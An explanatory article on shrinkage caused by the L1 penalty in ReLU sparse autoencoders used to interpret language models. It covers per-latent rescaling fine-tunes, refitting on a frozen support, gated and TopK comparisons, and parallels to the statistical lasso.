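# Fixing L1 shrinkage in ReLU sparse autoencoders: fine-tuning, thresholds, concave penalties and ProLU

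## What is a ReLU sparse autoencoder, and why does its L1 penalty make activations too small?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The standard SAE of 2023 and early 2024 underestimates how strongly each part is present, an error known as shrinkage or feature suppression. In the first months of 2024, several researchers tried to remove this error with small changes to the design.

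### From neurons to latents

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or a fragment of one) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is the output of one neuron, and interpreting these numbers one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's suggested explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but they seldom interfere much because only a few concepts are present on any one token.

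If that is right, an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length one, each f is a strength that is zero or positive, and b is a constant offset. There are more directions than x has entries, so infinitely many combinations of strengths could reproduce x. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token, and requiring this sparsity makes the problem solvable by ruling out most of those combinations.

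An SAE learns the directions and the strengths together. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector, and each hidden unit is a latent (many papers say "feature"). The encoder computes the strengths:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. So for each latent the encoder measures how far x points along that latent's encoder direction, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive. The latents with non-zero output on a given input are the support. A linear decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

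x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions d. Bricken and colleagues also subtract b_d from x before encoding, which is equivalent to using a different b_e. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron layer they studied in a one-layer transformer.

One of the resulting latents responds to Arabic script, and it shows that the strength of an activation carries information beyond whether the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The share of tokens that are Arabic rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

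### The loss

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following quantity, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + c · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The training loss adds the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, which penalizes inaccuracy, to an L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activations, and the L1 coefficient c (papers often write λ) sets its weight in the loss. Training holds every decoder column at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the matching column, without changing the reconstruction or the support. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this combination of ReLU encoder, linear decoder and L1 penalty the baseline SAE.

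The L1 penalty is a substitute for directly limiting the number of active latents, whatever their strength. Gradient descent can't minimize that number directly, because it jumps by whole units and stays flat in between. The L1 penalty has a slope that gradient descent can follow, and it still drives many activations to exactly zero. Ryan Tibshirani's statistics lecture notes, *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, explain why L1 became the standard choice. Among penalties built from a p-norm, only p = 1 gives both sparse solutions, which require p ≤ 1, and convexity, which requires p ≥ 1 and rules out bad local minima. The convexity argument is weaker for an SAE. The problem is convex when the decoder is fixed and only the activations are solved for, but an SAE learns its encoder and decoder at the same time.

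### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. Reconstruction error, or MSE, is the mean squared distance between the activation vectors and their reconstructions. Papers differ over whether to sum or average over the entries of the vector. Some also divide by the error of a trivial guess. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) divides by the error from always predicting the mean activation.

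A reconstruction with a small MSE can still lack information the language model needs. Researchers therefore replace the original vector with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure the model's next-token prediction loss, called the downstream loss. They often report it as "loss recovered", a scale on which 100% is the loss of the unmodified model and 0% is the loss when the vector is replaced with zeros. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the unmodified model, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, compared with 5.0 for zeros, so the SAE recovers 96%.

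A high score on this scale sounds better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer's output can damage a model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2% when they splice it into GPT-4, but the spliced model's loss only matches that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Raising c lowers L0 but increases error, so a single trained SAE is one point on a curve, and comparing two designs at different L0 means very little. Researchers therefore train each design at several values of c and plot error against L0. If one design's curve lies below the other's, that design is a Pareto improvement, meaning it has lower error at the same L0, or lower L0 at the same error.

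Even if one SAE clearly beats another on this plot, its latents may be no easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with exactly one active latent per token. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own latent, but it would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work and found none they trusted, so they also inspected latents by hand.

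### Shrinkage in one latent

The flaw shows up in the simplest possible case. Take a single latent whose decoder direction is already correct, and a concept present with true strength g. If the latent outputs a, the squared error is (a − g)², because the direction has length one, and the penalty is c·a. Training therefore looks for the a ≥ 0 that minimises

(a − g)² + c·a

The slope of this expression is 2(a − g) + c, which is zero at a = g − c/2. If g is greater than c/2, this value of a minimizes the expression. If g is c/2 or less, the expression rises over the whole permitted range, so the best output is zero.

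So the correct answer, a = g, is never the optimum, however small c may be. Near a = g the squared error is almost flat, and a tiny reduction in a costs next to nothing in accuracy while the penalty falls at the full rate c. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with c = 1 and a true strength of 1, where the best output is 1/2. With c = 0.4 the results are:

| True strength g | Output a | Amount lost | Share lost |
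|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% |

A concept with strength 0.2 or less disappears. Stronger activations all shrink by the same amount, so the weaker ones lose a larger share of their value, which distorts the relative strengths. The strongest activation here should be about 17 times the weakest, but in the output it is 48 times the weakest. Multiplying every activation by the same number can't correct this. For example, a factor of 1.25 would restore the middle value to 1 but leave the weakest at 0.125 and raise the strongest to 6.

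In this toy case, the amount of shrinkage doesn't depend on how often the concept occurs. If it is present on one token in a thousand, the error and the penalty are both divided by a thousand, so the minimum stays at the same activation. Changing the scale of the error term does move the minimum. Some implementations average the squared error over the d entries of the vector, which changes the constant to c·d/2. This is one reason values of c from different papers are hard to compare.

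The best output for every g is ReLU(g − c/2), which a baseline SAE can produce exactly with an encoder that points along the concept's direction and has a bias of −c/2. More training wouldn't correct the shrinkage, since this solution already minimizes the loss.

Real SAEs have thousands of overlapping latents, so the constant is only approximate. When two active latents have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and c = 0.4, their optimal activations each shrink by about 0.13 instead of 0.2, assuming both stay active. The shrinkage is smaller because each latent reconstructs part of what the other loses. If the directions partly oppose each other, each activation shrinks by more than 0.2.

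The length of a trained SAE's reconstructions isn't enough to measure shrinkage. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, an imperfect SAE produces reconstructions shorter than the original vectors even without shrinkage, because they leave out whatever it misses. In most layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, reconstructions average less than 90% of the original length. But an unbiased SAE whose error is 19% of the original vectors' average squared length would also give reconstructions about 90% as long.

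Their own measure, γ, avoids the problem. They find the single factor that minimizes the error when all reconstructions are multiplied by it, and γ is the inverse of that factor. A γ of 1 means no systematic bias, and a γ below 1 means shrinkage. On a one-layer language model, the baseline SAEs have γ below 1, and it falls further as the L1 coefficient rises, as the derivation predicts. The same is true on the larger Pythia-2.8B.

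### One coefficient, two effects

In the one-latent case, the L1 penalty sets a latent to zero if its strength is below c/2 and subtracts c/2 from it otherwise. Suppose overlap between directions produces spurious strengths of up to 0.5. Removing them requires c = 1, which also reduces every genuine activation by 0.5. Lowering c to 0.1 cuts that reduction to 0.05, but then every latent with a strength above 0.05 fires, so L0 rises.

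Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two jobs of the encoder: detecting which latents are active and estimating how active they are. Some pressure towards sparsity is necessary for detection, but the same pressure biases the estimates. Losing the weakest activations arguably does little harm, given how unreliable the weak end of the Arabic latent was, but that doesn't justify shrinking strong activations, which would have stayed in the support anyway. The 2024 repairs all try to keep the support sparse without shrinking the activations in it.

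Statisticians had known about the bias for decades. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, or "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". This form of linear regression limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty. When the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, as in the one-latent case. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, instead multiplies them all by a common factor and sets none to zero.

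Encoding a token with an SAE is close to solving a lasso problem in which the activation vector is the target, the decoder columns are the predictors and the latent activations are the coefficients. Each token gives a new problem, and the encoder approximates its solution in one pass.

An example from the 1996 paper separates selection from shrinkage. Tibshirani fitted a measure of prostate cancer to eight clinical predictors. The lasso kept the same three predictors as best subset selection, which limits the number of predictors but does not penalize their coefficients. The lasso's coefficients were smaller than those of the full regression, while the subset method's tended to be larger.

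Shrinkage can be useful in regression, where Tibshirani accepted some bias to get estimates that vary less from one sample to the next. An SAE trained on billions of activation vectors seems to need that reduction in variance less, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that shrinkage does not necessarily make the SAE sparser.

### Where to intervene

There are four ways to separate the choice of active latents from the shrinking of their activations. The least intrusive is to keep the trained SAE's choice of latents and re-estimate their strengths without the penalty. Gao and colleagues trace a version of this idea to the relaxed lasso and other older methods. Another is to train with a mild penalty, which distorts magnitudes only a little, and then set the extra weak activations to zero using a separate threshold.

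The other two fixes change the training itself. The first replaces the L1 penalty with a concave function, whose slope falls as the activation grows, so it pushes strong activations down less than L1 does. The second replaces the ReLU with ProLU. When a ReLU relies on a negative bias to screen out noise, that bias also lowers every activation that gets through. ProLU instead outputs zero below a learned threshold and the full value above it.

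## Can the magnitudes be repaired by fine-tuning without the penalty?

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey tried the least intrusive of these repairs. They trained SAEs normally, then switched off the L1 penalty and trained a few of the parameters a little longer. This corrected part of the shrinkage without increasing the number of active latents, but most of the reconstruction error remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of shrinkage.

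### The SAEs before the repair

Wright and Sharkey trained one SAE on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. The residual stream is the vector of 512 numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Each SAE had 2,048 latents. They trained each SAE for six passes over 100 million tokens of web text, with an L1 coefficient of 0.002. L0 ranged from 13 to 81 across the layers.

Their loss averages the squared error over the d entries of the vector, so the predicted shrinkage is c·d/2. With c = 0.002 and d = 512, that is about 0.51.

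The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the original length in the first five layers and 99.5% in the last. Splicing them into the language model also made its predictions substantially worse. Wright and Sharkey measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Their results imply a perplexity of about 40 for the unmodified model, and the reconstructions raised it to between 68 and 94.

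### One multiplier per latent

The repair inserts a vector of scales, s, between the encoder and the decoder:

x̂ = W_d (s ⊙ f(x)) + b_d

The symbol ⊙ means that each latent's activation is multiplied by its own scale. Training then continues on reconstruction error alone, with most of the original parameters frozen. Wright and Sharkey compared six choices of trainable parameters, all including the scales, and ran each on the same 100 million tokens. Most runs converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, far sooner than the original training did. As a control, they trained the original SAEs for the same number of additional tokens with the penalty still on.

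Three of the six choices left the encoder alone. Averaged over the six layers, they gave these results:

| What was trained | Reduction in MSE | Share of perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the original SAE, with the penalty | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scales only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales, decoder bias and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The perplexity gap is the difference in perplexity between the model with the reconstruction and the unmodified model. The control hardly changed, so extra training doesn't explain the gains.

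About a third of the best result, on both measures, depends on letting the decoder directions change, which goes beyond repairing magnitudes. When only the scales are fine-tuned, a latent fires on the same tokens as before, its activations keep the same order, and it contributes the same direction to the reconstruction, so any interpretation of it should still hold. When the directions can also change, the latent still fires on the same tokens but contributes a slightly different direction. The average cosine similarity between a direction before and after fine-tuning was 0.983, an angle of about 11 degrees. The directions rotated most for latents that fired often and weakly.

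Here are the results by layer for the version that trains the whole decoder:

| Layer | L0, before and after | Relative length | MSE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.0159 → 0.0154 | 93.8 → 78.8 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.0270 → 0.0257 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.0431 → 0.0379 | 85.3 → 75.2 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.0507 → 0.0454 | 85.1 → 75.7 |
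| 5 | 49.8 | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.0645 → 0.0582 | 67.6 → 61.8 |
| 6 | 80.7 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.1167 → 0.1024 | 73.2 → 61.3 |

These are worthwhile gains for a procedure that takes little compute, but the repaired SAEs' reconstructions are still poor substitutes for the original activations. Using the layer 1 reconstructions gives almost twice the perplexity of the unmodified model.

The last layer's reconstructions already had the right average length before fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning reduced its MSE by the largest percentage of any layer and, if the unmodified perplexity is about 40, closed the largest share of the perplexity gap. Fine-tuning must therefore have raised some contributions and lowered others, or improved the directions, rather than making everything longer.

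### Why the encoder stays frozen

The other three choices trained the encoder's biases, the encoder's and decoder's biases, or the encoder's biases and directions. All three made many more latents fire, even the mildest, which changed only one bias per latent.

In the one-latent case, the encoder's bias of −0.51 both shrinks genuine activations and blocks spurious ones. Without the penalty, gradient descent moves the bias toward zero to restore the genuine activations, which lets the spurious ones through.

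Without the L1 penalty, nothing in the loss limits how many latents activate. Fine-tuning therefore favors activating any extra latent that reduces the squared error even slightly, and with four times as many latents as vector entries, many dense combinations reconstruct well. Sparsity made the solution interpretable, so a lower MSE obtained by losing it isn't much use.

Positive scales can't cause this problem because they are applied after the ReLU. A latent that outputs zero still contributes zero, and one with a positive output stays active, so L0 in the table is the same before and after.

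Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, however, that fine-tuning all of an SAE's parameters in this way would sacrifice sparsity or the interpretability of its directions. The frozen parameters therefore keep whatever bias L1 training left in them. Rescaling also can't recover a concept that the penalty eliminated entirely, because an activation of zero stays zero when multiplied.

### What a multiplier can and can't undo

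The penalty subtracts a constant, but the scale multiplies. If the constant is δ, a latent with true strength g outputs a = g − δ, and the exact correction is a + δ. The scale has to approximate this with s·a. The value of s that minimizes the squared error, counting only the tokens on which the latent fires, is

s = 1 + δ · mean(a) / mean(a²)

Suppose δ is 0.5 and the true strength is equally often 1 or 5. The latent then outputs 0.5 or 4.5. The scale that minimizes squared error is about 1.12, which changes these outputs to 0.56 and 5.05. The strong activation is now nearly right, but the weak one has barely improved. Squared error gives most weight to the strong activations, and the scale of 2 needed to correct the weak one would raise the strong one to 9.

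In this idealized setting, the best scale removes a share of the shrinkage error equal to mean(a)² / mean(a²). The share is 100% only if the latent always fires at the same strength. It is 61% in the example, and 50% if the standard deviation of a latent's activations equals their mean. So even perfectly trained scales leave some shrinkage, mostly in the weak activations.

### Does the correction follow the theory?

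The formula predicts that a latent that usually fires strongly needs a scale close to 1, because the lost 0.51 is a small fraction of its activation, and that a latent that usually fires weakly needs a larger scale. How often a latent fires shouldn't matter, since frequency drops out of the one-latent calculation.

Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions on the latents in layer 5, using the version that trains the whole decoder and leaving out latents that fired so rarely that they were effectively dead. As predicted, the learned scaling fell with the logarithm of average activation strength (correlation −0.71). But it rose with the logarithm of firing frequency (correlation 0.79), which the theory hadn't predicted. They report similar results for the other layers.

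Strength and frequency each have an effect when the other is held fixed, with partial correlations of −0.50 for strength and 0.65 for frequency, so frequency has the larger effect. This control matters because strong latents tend to be rare, and one effect could have been a side effect of the other. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.58 between strength and frequency.

A second test uses the amount added to each latent's average activation instead of the factor. If every latent had lost the same constant, this amount would be unrelated to strength. The simple correlation with strength is close to zero, at −0.08, but with frequency held fixed it is 0.38, so stronger latents received somewhat larger additions than equally frequent weak ones. The correlation with frequency is 0.57, or 0.65 with strength held fixed. The constant-subtraction theory gets the broad pattern of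 the scales right but doesn't fully explain what fine-tuning corrected.

### Regression dilution

Frequency can also affect activations through regression dilution, which has nothing to do with the penalty. In this standard statistical effect, noise in the input to a linear regression makes the fitted slope too small. When the noise has the same variance as the true input, the fitted slope is half its correct value.

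An SAE's encoder directions overlap, so a latent for one concept also responds a little to others. This interference makes some of its activations false. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on one token in 10,000, and interference produces an equally strong false activation on another token in 10,000. Half of the latent's activations are then false, so the output that minimizes squared error is 0.5. If the concept instead appears on one token in 100, with the same number of false activations, the best output is 0.99. Rare concepts therefore come out too weak, even if c is zero.

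Tuning the decoder can't repair this, because the scale already comes from a least-squares fit to the encoder's noisy output, and refitting it gives the same diluted value. The only remedy is for the encoder to separate the true activations from the false ones.

For this reason, Wright and Sharkey expected the learned scales to be unrelated to frequency despite regression dilution, which was present before fine-tuning and would remain afterwards. The correlation they found remains unexplained. One possible explanation is that rare latents hadn't finished training. A latent's scale can only adjust on tokens where the latent fires, and Wright and Sharkey recommend training beyond apparent convergence for studying very rare latents. Unfinished training would leave rare latents with scales too close to their starting values, which would produce a correlation in the observed direction.

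### Why not add the constant back?

Since the theory predicts the missing amount, adding 0.51 to every active latent seems simpler than fine-tuning. For a single isolated latent, this would be exact and, unlike multiplying by a constant, would work equally well for weak and strong activations.

It stops being exact when active latents overlap. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, write the lasso's solution as an ordinary least-squares fit on the selected predictors, minus a shrinkage term. Translated to one token of an SAE, with D for the matrix of decoder directions active on that token, the term is

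(c·d/2) · (DᵀD)⁻¹ · 1

where 1 is a vector of ones. The matrix DᵀD contains the cosine similarities between the active directions. If they are all at right angles, it is the identity matrix and every latent loses exactly c·d/2. If two latents are active and their cosine similarity is ρ, each loses c·d/2 divided by 1 + ρ. With the values used here, that is 0.34 for a similarity of 0.5 and 1.02 for a similarity of −0.5. The right correction for a latent therefore depends on which other latents are active, and it changes from token to token.

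Adding a constant also inflates false activations. A latent that fires at 0.01 because of interference would jump to 0.52, whereas multiplying by 1.1 would raise it only to 0.011. Adding a constant does the most harm to weak activations, which are the least reliable.

The formula also assumes that the encoder finds the best possible activations. The encoder only estimates them with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which introduces further errors. The measured corrections varied with frequency, so no single constant could match them. Fitting the correction to data doesn't require knowing where the bias comes from.

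Rajamanoharan and colleagues later froze a baseline SAE trained on a one-layer language model and learned both a rescaling and a shift for each latent. They applied these to the magnitude estimate and used the original encoder to determine whether each latent was active. This removed the shrinkage as measured by γ.

### The same repair in statistics

Statisticians had been refitting the lasso in this way for years. Bühlmann and Meier describe how a penalty large enough to remove irrelevant predictors also shrinks the coefficients of the important ones, the same conflict that SAE researchers later faced.

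The simplest remedy, post-lasso, uses the lasso to select the predictors with non-zero coefficients, then re-estimates those coefficients with an ordinary, unpenalized regression on the selected predictors. This removes the whole shrinkage term in the formula above.

If the lasso selects the wrong predictors, the second step gives unbiased estimates for the wrong model. *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2010) showed that even when the lasso misses some relevant predictors, post-lasso has a smaller bias than the lasso, and its error falls at least as fast as the sample grows. Intuitively, this is because the lasso tends to miss only predictors with small coefficients. If the lasso catches all the relevant predictors and selects few others, post-lasso converges strictly faster than the lasso.

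Their simulations had 500 predictors, of which 5 mattered, and 100 observations. With very weak signals, refitting made little difference. With signals of intermediate strength, it clearly beat the lasso. With strong signals, the best results came from dropping the smallest lasso coefficients before refitting, because the lasso had selected too many predictors.

The relaxed lasso is a less drastic version. *Relaxed Lasso* (Meinshausen, 2007) proposed a two-stage procedure in which a strong penalty can choose the predictors and a weaker one can estimate their coefficients. Hastie and colleagues use a simplified form that takes a weighted average of the lasso coefficients and the refitted ones. This form performed best overall in their simulations. It did about as well as the lasso on noisy data, where some shrinkage helps, and about as well as best subset selection on clean data, where shrinkage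 only hurts.

Wright and Sharkey's method follows the same plan, and they cite post-lasso as a precedent. For an SAE, a literal post-lasso would solve a new least-squares problem for the active latents on each token, so the correction would vary between tokens. Their method instead fits one scale per latent to all tokens at once. The scales add almost no computation after training, but they can only correct a latent's average error, and the theorems about post-lasso don't apply to them.

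### From repair to measurement

Fitting one multiplier per latent later became a diagnostic tool. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studies crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single activation but two decoder vectors, one for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to find what fine-tuning adds to a model. If a latent's decoder vector for the original model has length zero, the concept appears to be new in the fine-tuned model.

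The L1 penalty in a crosscoder applies to the activation multiplied by the lengths of both directions. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the original, the penalty can shrink the original model's direction to zero, which makes the concept falsely appear new.

To detect this, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new latent and find the multiplier that makes its contribution best fit the original model's activations. They do the same for the fine-tuned model and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction errors instead of the activations isolates shrinkage, because a concept whose direction has shrunk to zero remains in the error.

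They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model. Some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of substantial shrinkage. Many also failed a related test, which showed that other latents already represented the same information in the base model. The error ratios were close to zero in a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents directly instead of using an L1 penalty. Shrinkage had distorted the magnitudes and also led to false conclusions about which concepts a model contains.

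### Short fine-tunes with a different goal

More recent work also briefly fine-tunes trained SAEs, but to preserve the language model's predictions rather than to recover the true activation strengths. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trains SAEs on reconstruction error as usual, then adds KL divergence to the loss, with equal weight, for the last 25 million tokens. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. This fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap in downstream loss.

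Unlike Wright and Sharkey's procedure, Karvonen's trains all of the SAE's weights, including the encoder. For ReLU SAEs, it preserves sparsity by keeping the L1 penalty and adjusting its coefficient up or down by 0.1% at each step to hold L0 at its target. The pressure that causes shrinkage therefore remains throughout fine-tuning.

Shrinkage cannot account for all of the gain either. The same procedure also improved the downstream loss of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and have no L1 penalty. SAEs trained only on reconstruction error must have some other flaw, and it appears to be simple. Changing the SAE's weights by a matrix of rank 2, an extremely restricted update, captured more than half of the benefit of changing them freely. Small correction layers placed after the SAE captured about 60% of that benefit, and added almost nothing on top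 of the full fine-tune.

The paper mentions shrinkage only as a possible explanation for why fine-tuning changed ReLU SAEs more than TopK SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests of how useful SAEs are for interpretability. The ReLU SAEs improved on some tests, such as whether single latents match known concepts, and got worse on others, such as removing spurious correlations from a classifier. Karvonen suggests that shrinkage may have given ReLU SAEs more room to improve, but also that their worse reconstructions may explain the larger change. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

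Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE unchanged and adjust the language model around it. They add low-rank adapters, which are small trainable corrections to the model's frozen weight matrices, and train them to minimize the KL divergence from the original model. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the downstream loss gap for SAEs on Gemma 2 models.

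For these SAEs, they placed adapters only in the layers after the SAE. Adapters in earlier layers would change the SAE's inputs and therefore the number of active latents (L0). Like Wright and Sharkey's frozen encoder, this restriction keeps L0 unchanged. Here too, a small correction achieved most of the improvement, with adapters in only the next layer giving 88% of the gain from adapting all the later layers.

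The adapters don't change any latent's activation for a given input. If they were fitted around a baseline SAE, an activation that should be 1 but comes out as 0.5 would stay at 0.5, and the later layers would learn to compensate. That may be enough for someone who wants to run the model with an SAE inserted and accepts interpreting a slightly altered model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read a concept's strength from the latent.

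## How much of the reconstruction error does shrinkage explain?

Wright and Sharkey's most thorough repair reduced MSE by about 9% and closed 24% of the perplexity gap. Either a fixed multiplier per latent is too crude to undo most of the shrinkage, or shrinkage didn't cause most of the error. An SAE also reconstructs badly if the wrong latents fire or if its decoder directions are off, and correcting the magnitudes fixes neither problem. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published a test that isolates the effect of the magnitudes by finding the best possible ones for each token separately.

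### Refitting on a frozen support

The test leaves the SAE's weights alone. For each activation vector x, run the encoder, keep the support and throw away the activations. Then solve

minimize ‖x − b_d − D·a‖² over all a ≥ 0

where D holds the decoder columns of the latents in the support and a holds their new activations. All other latents stay at zero, so L0 can't rise. The condition a ≥ 0 restricts the answer to values that a ReLU could output.

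The expression contains no penalty, so this is post-lasso for an SAE, with a sign constraint added. The problem is convex, and Gao and colleagues solve it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the error and resets any negative value to zero. If the ordinary least-squares solution, (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ(x − b_d), has no negative values, it is the answer.

Take two concepts with strengths 2 and 1, whose decoder directions are correct and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With c = 0.4, the activations that minimize the L1 loss are 1.87 and 0.87. A third concept, at right angles to both, has strength 0.2, just weak enough for the penalty to silence its latent. The vector x − b_d then has inner products of 2.5 and 2 with the two active directions, and refitting solves

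a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 2.5

0.5a₁ + a₂ = 2

The solution is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the true strengths. The squared error falls from 0.093 to 0.040, so wrong magnitudes accounted for 57% of the original error. The remaining 0.040 comes from the missing third concept. The penalty caused that error too, but refitting can't repair it, and it counts as a selection error in this test.

If an encoder solves the L1 problem exactly, refitting removes (c/2)² · 1ᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹1 of error on each token. When the active directions are all at right angles to each other, this equals the number of active latents times (c/2)².

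Real encoders don't solve the problem exactly, which complicates the test. Suppose there is no penalty, but each latent's encoder direction is a copy of its decoder direction. In the same example, the latents output the raw inner products, 2.5 and 2, because each picks up half of the other's strength. Refitting again gives 2 and 1. This removes a squared error of 1.75, but none of that error comes from shrinkage.

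Training adjusts the encoder to reduce this interference. But because there are far more latents than vector entries, one matrix multiplication can't cancel it for every combination of latents. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that shallow encoders implicitly rely on nearly orthogonal directions, which limits how well they can extract correlated features.

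A fall in error after refitting is therefore weak evidence of shrinkage. The direction in which the activations move is much better evidence. Once training has converged, a small change to a latent's encoder bias no longer lowers the loss. Setting that slope to zero gives

mean of dᵢ · (x − x̂) over the tokens where latent i fires = c/2

So a converged baseline SAE's reconstruction falls short by an average of c/2 along each active latent's direction. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, the corresponding average is zero. This average is weighted by activation, because the TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues has no bias of its own. Unless the active directions overlap in some unusual way, refitting should raise activations in the baseline SAE and leave their average about the same in the TopK SAE.

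### ReLU against TopK

Gao and colleagues found that refitting tended to raise the activations of ReLU SAEs, while in TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and not consistently up or down.

Both ReLU and TopK SAEs improved noticeably in MSE and downstream loss. The TopK gain can't come from undoing shrinkage, so it must come from correcting an encoder that overestimates on some tokens and underestimates on others. Some of the ReLU gain presumably has the same source.

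Refitting closed only part of the gap between the ReLU and TopK SAEs. A refitted ReLU SAE has the best magnitudes possible for its active latents and decoder, so the rest of the gap must come from which latents fire or from the decoder directions.

Some separate evidence suggests that the supports differ in quality. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent with a set of short token patterns, then measured the share of its activations that those patterns predicted. For SAEs of the same width and similar L0, this share was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly more false predictions. They interpreted this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A refit doesn't remove most such activations, because even an irrelevant direction usually reduces the squared error a little at some small positive strength.

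### A rescale and shift on a frozen baseline

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had asked a similar question two months earlier about their own design, the gated SAE. Its encoder has two paths that share the same directions. One path determines whether a latent is active and the other computes its strength, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. Gated SAEs beat baseline SAEs at equal L0, and the team ran an experiment to test whether the absence of shrinkage was the only reason.

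They compared the gated SAE with their frozen baseline SAE, the one with a learned rescaling and shift for each latent. When the original encoder activates a latent, its corrected activation is

ReLU(eʳ · w·(x − b_d) + m)

where w is the frozen encoder direction, eʳ is the rescaling and m is the shift. The result has exactly the architecture of a gated SAE of the same width, so any remaining difference between the two lies in the directions and in the rule for when a latent fires.

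This correction removed the shrinkage but improved loss recovered only a little, and a large gap to the gated SAE remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that most of the gated SAE's advantage comes from better encoder and decoder directions, and only a small part from fixing shrinkage.

The experiment covers one small model and one set of activations, and its choice of baseline makes the unexplained part look somewhat larger than it is. The baseline had the same width as the gated SAE, although a training step for the gated SAE can take 50% more compute. The paper's main benchmark compensates by making the baseline 1.5 times as wide. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, that the gap to an equal-width baseline is larger than the gap to the wider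 one.

γ only measures whether multiplying all reconstructions by a single number would reduce the error. Even when γ is 1, individual tokens can have sizeable errors, which a per-token refit would remove but a fixed rescale and shift does not.

### How the penalty can bend the directions

If magnitudes aren't the main problem, the L1 penalty may still be the cause, because it also influences the directions that the SAE learns. Suppose two concepts at right angles often occur together, each with strength 1. With the correct decoder directions, their activations sum to 2. If each direction tilts 15 degrees toward the other, the SAE can reconstruct the pair perfectly with activations of 0.82 each, which sum to 1.63. The error and L0 are unchanged, but the penalty is 18% lower.

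When one of the concepts occurs alone, the tilted directions miss about 7% of that concept's squared length. Training will still produce the tilt if the two concepts occur together often enough. Neither a multiplier nor a refit can reverse the tilt, since both keep the decoder's directions.

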